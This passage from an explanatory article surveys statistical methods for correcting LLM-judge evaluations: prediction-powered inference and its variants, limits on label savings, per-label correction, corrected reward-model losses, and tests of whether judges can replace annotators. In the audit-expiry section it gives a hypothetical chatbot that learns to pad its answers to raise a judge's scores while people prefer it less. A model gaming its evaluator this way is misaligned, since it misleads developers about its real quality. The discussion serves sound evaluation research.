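Xu and Sun's remedy, Filtered PPI, uses machine verdicts only where they are likely to help. A machine judge might agree with people on coding questions and disagree with them on jokes, so that its overall correlation with human preferences is zero even though its coding verdicts are informative. Xu and Sun trained classifiers to predict from the text whether GPT-5.2 and the human voter would agree, and used the predictions as the filter. Applying the same filter to both the audited and the machine-rated comparisons keeps the estimate unbiased.

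They tested this with 100 to 500 human labels, drawing 1,000 random samples for each setting. Filtered PPI had a smaller average error than human labels alone or either standard form of PPI, while PPI++ barely improved on human labels alone. The method also needs human votes to train its classifiers, so those votes count toward the total number of labels it requires.

### The factor-of-two limit

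Dorner and colleagues prove that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, even with unlimited machine ratings.

For example, suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a judge makes 100 mistakes marking the answers. At best, the judge marks all 100 wrong answers as wrong, and 100 correct ones too. Half of its "wrong" verdicts are then mistaken, ρ is 0.67, and each human label is worth 1.8 human labels used without the judge. If the judge instead catches only 50 of the wrong answers and rejects 50 correct ones, each human label is worth 1.25. The best case approaches 2 as the model and the judge both become more accurate, but never exceeds it.

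The limit doesn't apply when the judge is more accurate than the model. In experiments on MT-Bench and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Dorner and colleagues rarely found savings above a factor of two, and only when leading models judged much weaker ones. A judge with an answer key or access to a database might also avoid the limit, since it can check an answer it couldn't have produced.

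For comparisons between two systems, the evaluated model's score is its win rate, so the condition holds when the judge agrees with people no more often than the model wins. GPT-4-1106-Preview met it, with 72% agreement and a 76% win rate. The two evenly matched chatbots in the first example didn't, so a better judge could have saved more than half the human labels. A judge that agreed with people on 95% of pairs and erred equally in both directions would have cut the number needed to about a fifth.

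The proof also covers only unbiased methods. When human labels are very scarce, a small bias can be worth accepting in return for less noise. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) restrict the judge's error rates to a plausible range estimated from the audit. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all items alike. Estimating the error rates separately for different levels of judge confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative.

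### Correcting an average or correcting each label

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) can show that a judge overstates a win rate by 10 points, but not which of its 10,000 verdicts are wrong. The corrected win rate may be enough to decide whether to release a model. Using the verdicts as training labels means correcting them individually, which requires assumptions about why the judge errs.

Bridge, a method from Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, assumes that

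judge's score = β · human score + γ · features

The features are possible causes of disagreement, such as length or sentiment. A few human labels are enough to estimate β and γ, and the developer can then solve for the human score of every item. Suppose a judge gives a longer answer a 73% chance of winning, or a log-odds score of 1. If β is 1 and the extra length added 0.8, the corrected score is 0.2 and the chance of winning falls to 55%.

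Maia Polo and colleagues tested Bridge with six judges on two benchmarks and found that its predictions matched human ratings better than the judges' original verdicts did. But if a judge rates falsely confident answers too highly and none of Bridge's features measures confidence, the corrected labels will keep that error. PPI would still get the average right, because it adjusts for the measured difference between people and the judge, whatever its cause. A developer can combine the two by correcting each label with Bridge, then applying PPI to the corrected labels with a fresh set of human ratings.

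A third approach separates the judge's two kinds of mistake. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, want to certify that a system's failure rate is below a limit. From the audit they estimate how often the judge flags bad answers (its true positive rate) and good ones (its false positive rate), and then convert the limit:

limit for the judge's flags = false positive rate + (true positive rate − false positive rate) × real limit

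Suppose the highest acceptable failure rate is 25%. If a judge flags 90% of bad answers and 20% of good ones, it will flag 37.5% of the answers from a system at that limit. Uncertainty about the judge's two rates makes the test stricter. With 100 human-labeled answers and 10,000 machine-rated ones, a system would pass only if its corrected failure rate was below about 16%. With the 100 human labels alone, it could pass at about 18%, so using this judge makes the test worse. If the judge wrongly flagged only 5% of good answers, the system could pass at about 20%. Feng and colleagues derive how good a judge must be to improve on human labels alone. They accept somewhat less statistical power than PPI to learn what kind of mistakes the judge makes.

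### Putting the correction into a reward model's loss

The same correction works inside a training loss. Xu and Sun give a general form, which for a reward model becomes

corrected loss = human loss on n pairs + λ · (machine loss on N pairs − machine loss on the same n pairs)

Each term is an average Bradley-Terry loss. The "machine loss" uses the judge's labels, and the "human loss" uses people's. If both kinds of pair come from the same source, the last two terms cancel on average, so the corrected loss has the same expected value as the loss on human labels.

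For a reward model that computes a weighted sum of features, setting λ to 1 makes the gradient simple:

gradient = −average over N of (machine label − p) · d − average over n of (human label − machine label) · d

A label is 1 if the rater picks the first answer and 0 if not, p is the reward model's prediction, and d is the difference between the two answers' features. The audit corrects the judge's error on each feature. Suppose length is the only feature, and the judge picks the longer answer 70% of the time while people pick it 50% of the time. Training on the judge's labels alone would give the longer answer a lead of 0.85. The correction subtracts 20 percentage points from the judge's 70%, so the fitted model predicts 50% and the longer answer has no lead.

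A few hundred audited pairs can measure one bias like this fairly well, but a reward model with thousands of features needs thousands of corrections, and most of them would be noisy. A large enough network could also push its scores to extremes on audited pairs where the person and the judge disagree. An ordinary loss levels off near zero once the model strongly prefers the right answer, but the corrected loss subtracts the loss on the judge's label, so on these pairs it keeps falling as the model widens the gap. Training would therefore need early stopping or a penalty on large scores.

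Xu and Sun tested the corrected loss in simulations of four-feature logistic regression, the same kind of fit as a simple reward model. They used 100 to 1,000 true labels and at least 10,000 machine labels. The PPI++ loss gave more accurate weights than the true labels alone, and the filtered version did better still.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds the correction to a Bradley-Terry model that ranks whole systems instead of single answers. Such rankings can be very uncertain when they rely on human votes alone. In October 2026, the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard could have belonged anywhere from 1st to 29th. In experiments with real prompts, answers and judge scores, the corrected method gave more precise rankings than human feedback alone. In fully simulated experiments, it reduced evaluation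 costs by up to 53%.

Their method also lets researchers actively choose which pairs of systems people compare. It divides each human label's contribution by the probability of selecting that pair, so a label for a pair with a 10% chance of selection counts five times as much as one for a pair with a 50% chance. Without these weights, the selection rule could change the ranking. Sargent and colleagues prove that some random selection must continue as long as the judge is imperfect.

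These gains may not carry over to reward models for text, which have far more weights to estimate than the 19 scores needed to rank 20 systems. A direct test would train one reward model on the human labels alone, another on pooled human and machine labels, and a third with the corrected loss. People could then compare the answers each model scores highest.

### Whether a judge may replace annotators

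A developer may simply want to know whether a judge is good enough to use in place of hired annotators. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one annotator.
2. On each item, measure how well the judge and the missing annotator each match the remaining annotators.
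3. Record how often the judge does at least as well as the missing annotator, and how often the annotator does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the judge's share is higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance, ε, for the lower cost of machine labels.
5. Repeat this for every annotator and adjust for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

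Suppose the judge does better than one annotator on 15 of 100 items, does worse on 12 and ties on 73. The judge does at least as well as the annotator on 88% of items, and the annotator does at least as well as the judge on 85%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.28). With ε at 10 points, the test only has to show that the judge isn't more than 10 points worse, and the result is statistically significant (p = 0.007). A judge can therefore pass without evidence that it is better than the annotator, or even as good.

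At least one of six language models passed on nine of Calderon and colleagues' ten datasets. A later test, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), doesn't require the same people to rate every item, and it gave less favourable results. It repeatedly draws a panel of human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label, and checks whether the panel's agreement falls. By default, with a panel of three, it allows disagreement to rise by at most 10%. If human agreement is 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, disagreement is 0.40, so agreement with the judge on the panel must stay above 0.56.

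Omar and colleagues tested 18 language models on 20 datasets, and the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%). With the best of five prompting techniques for each, they passed in 95 (47%), though trying five techniques also gives a judge more chances to pass by luck. Models that would pass with 300 items often needed only about 100. The researchers recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that there is little shared judgment to preserve.

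Both tests compare a judge with one typical annotator, but a developer who adopts the judge will usually use it to replace all the annotators. A judge could pass either test by making fewer mistakes than the average annotator, but if those mistakes all favour long answers, a reward model trained on its labels could still learn to prefer padding. Omar and colleagues also warn that a judge can pass even if it matches a smaller group of annotators poorly, and they suggest testing each group separately.

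### Why an audit expires

A judge's average error depends on the system it is judging. Dorner and colleagues show how badly a correction can transfer by using a model's own answers as the answer key. Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. Models A and B are right on those 80 as well, and A gets 5 of the others right while B gets 10. Every time a model corrects one of the judge's mistakes, the judge marks it wrong:

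| | True score | Judge's score | Correct adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85 | 95 | −10 |
| Model B | 90 | 90 | 0 |

The judge ranks the models in the wrong order, and applying model A's adjustment to model B would give model B a score of 80. More generally, a judge that agrees with the truth 85% of the time can overstate one model's score by up to 15 points and understate another's by as much.

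Training a chatbot on the judge's scores makes an old audit even less reliable. Suppose the company in the first example does this, and the judge's reported win rate rises from 61% to 75%. The old correction of −10 points would put the true win rate at 65%. But if the chatbot had mostly learned to pad its answers, people might prefer it only 45% of the time, and the right correction would be −30 points. The company can find this out only by having people rate the retrained chatbot's answers.

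Random samples also tend to miss rare faults, so it helps to audit more of the highest-scoring answers. Those answers then need less weight in the estimated average, as in Sargent and colleagues' method. Labels used to train or select the chatbot can't also be used to audit it, because the chatbot may fit their errors.

### When the human labels are also doubtful

PPI corrects a judge's estimate towards whatever the people in the audit chose. If they miss a hidden difference between two answers, the corrected estimate won't reflect it either.

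Some paid raters may ask a language model for the answer instead of judging for themselves. This would make the machine judge look better than it is. Suppose 30% of the labels in the first example came from a model that always agrees with the judge. Measured agreement would rise from 80% to 86%, and the correction would shrink from −10 points to −7. Each human label would seem to provide as much information as 2.1 labels instead of 1.6. The company's estimate would be biased by three points, and the company would be too confident in it.

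Researchers can catch some of this. For *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) recruited people on Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They added a button that only automated browsers could detect, hid keywords in the page that would show up in the conversation logs if a program copied them, and included attention checks. After reviewing the submissions by hand, they replaced ten participants and ended with 162. Such checks work best against programs that fill in the whole survey, and a person who types the question into a chatbot on their phone would be much harder to detect.

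Morabito and colleagues studied another problem, the effect of people's expectations on their ratings. Each participant used one of six GPT or Claude models to recreate an image, write a message and invent funny acronyms. An introductory page described the model accurately, as better than it was, or as worse. Before using the model, people who had read the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who had read the unflattering one. The gap narrowed after the three tasks but didn't close. GPT-5's quality scores for the finished work depended on the actual model, not the description.

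The change in people's impressions was related to whether the model had met their expectations and whether they had become more confident working with it, but not to the quality of their work. The link with expectations is partly built in, since someone who says a model exceeded expectations will probably rate it higher than before.

The paper extends its conclusion to the votes behind public leaderboards, which goes beyond what the experiment tested. Each participant rated one model and knew its supposed name, while Arena hides the models' names from its voters. In an audit, the developer can avoid most of this effect by hiding which system wrote each answer. Asking about the result instead of overall satisfaction would also help, since satisfied readers in the customer-service study were no more likely than other readers to have read a successful conversation.

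Expert audits often depend on very few people. If specialists' individual preference rates for a new system have a standard deviation of 10 points, averaging five specialists leaves a standard error of about 4.5 points, however many answers each one rates. The usual PPI formula treats every label as independent, so it would leave out this uncertainty. Arnal and colleagues acknowledge that another group of business specialists would have produced different numbers. They also say that the benchmark becomes harder to extend to new models as the original specialists become unavailable. Using new specialists for a new model would mix differences between the people with differences between the models.

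Carefully choosing which items experts rate can reduce how many they need to rate. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh et al., 2026) estimates how well a judge's scores correlate with human scores. It draws 20 random sets of items, measures how well the judge's scores correlate with those of other language models on each set, and keeps the set where that correlation is closest to its value across all the items. People then rate only that set. Compared with random selection, this reduced the average estimation error by 18.7%, equivalent to needing 32.5% fewer human labels, and saved up to $1,042 on a medical dataset.

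The saving depends on how well the other language models identify representative items. If they share the judge's errors, a set they identify as representative can still contain too few of the cases on which experts would disagree with the judge.
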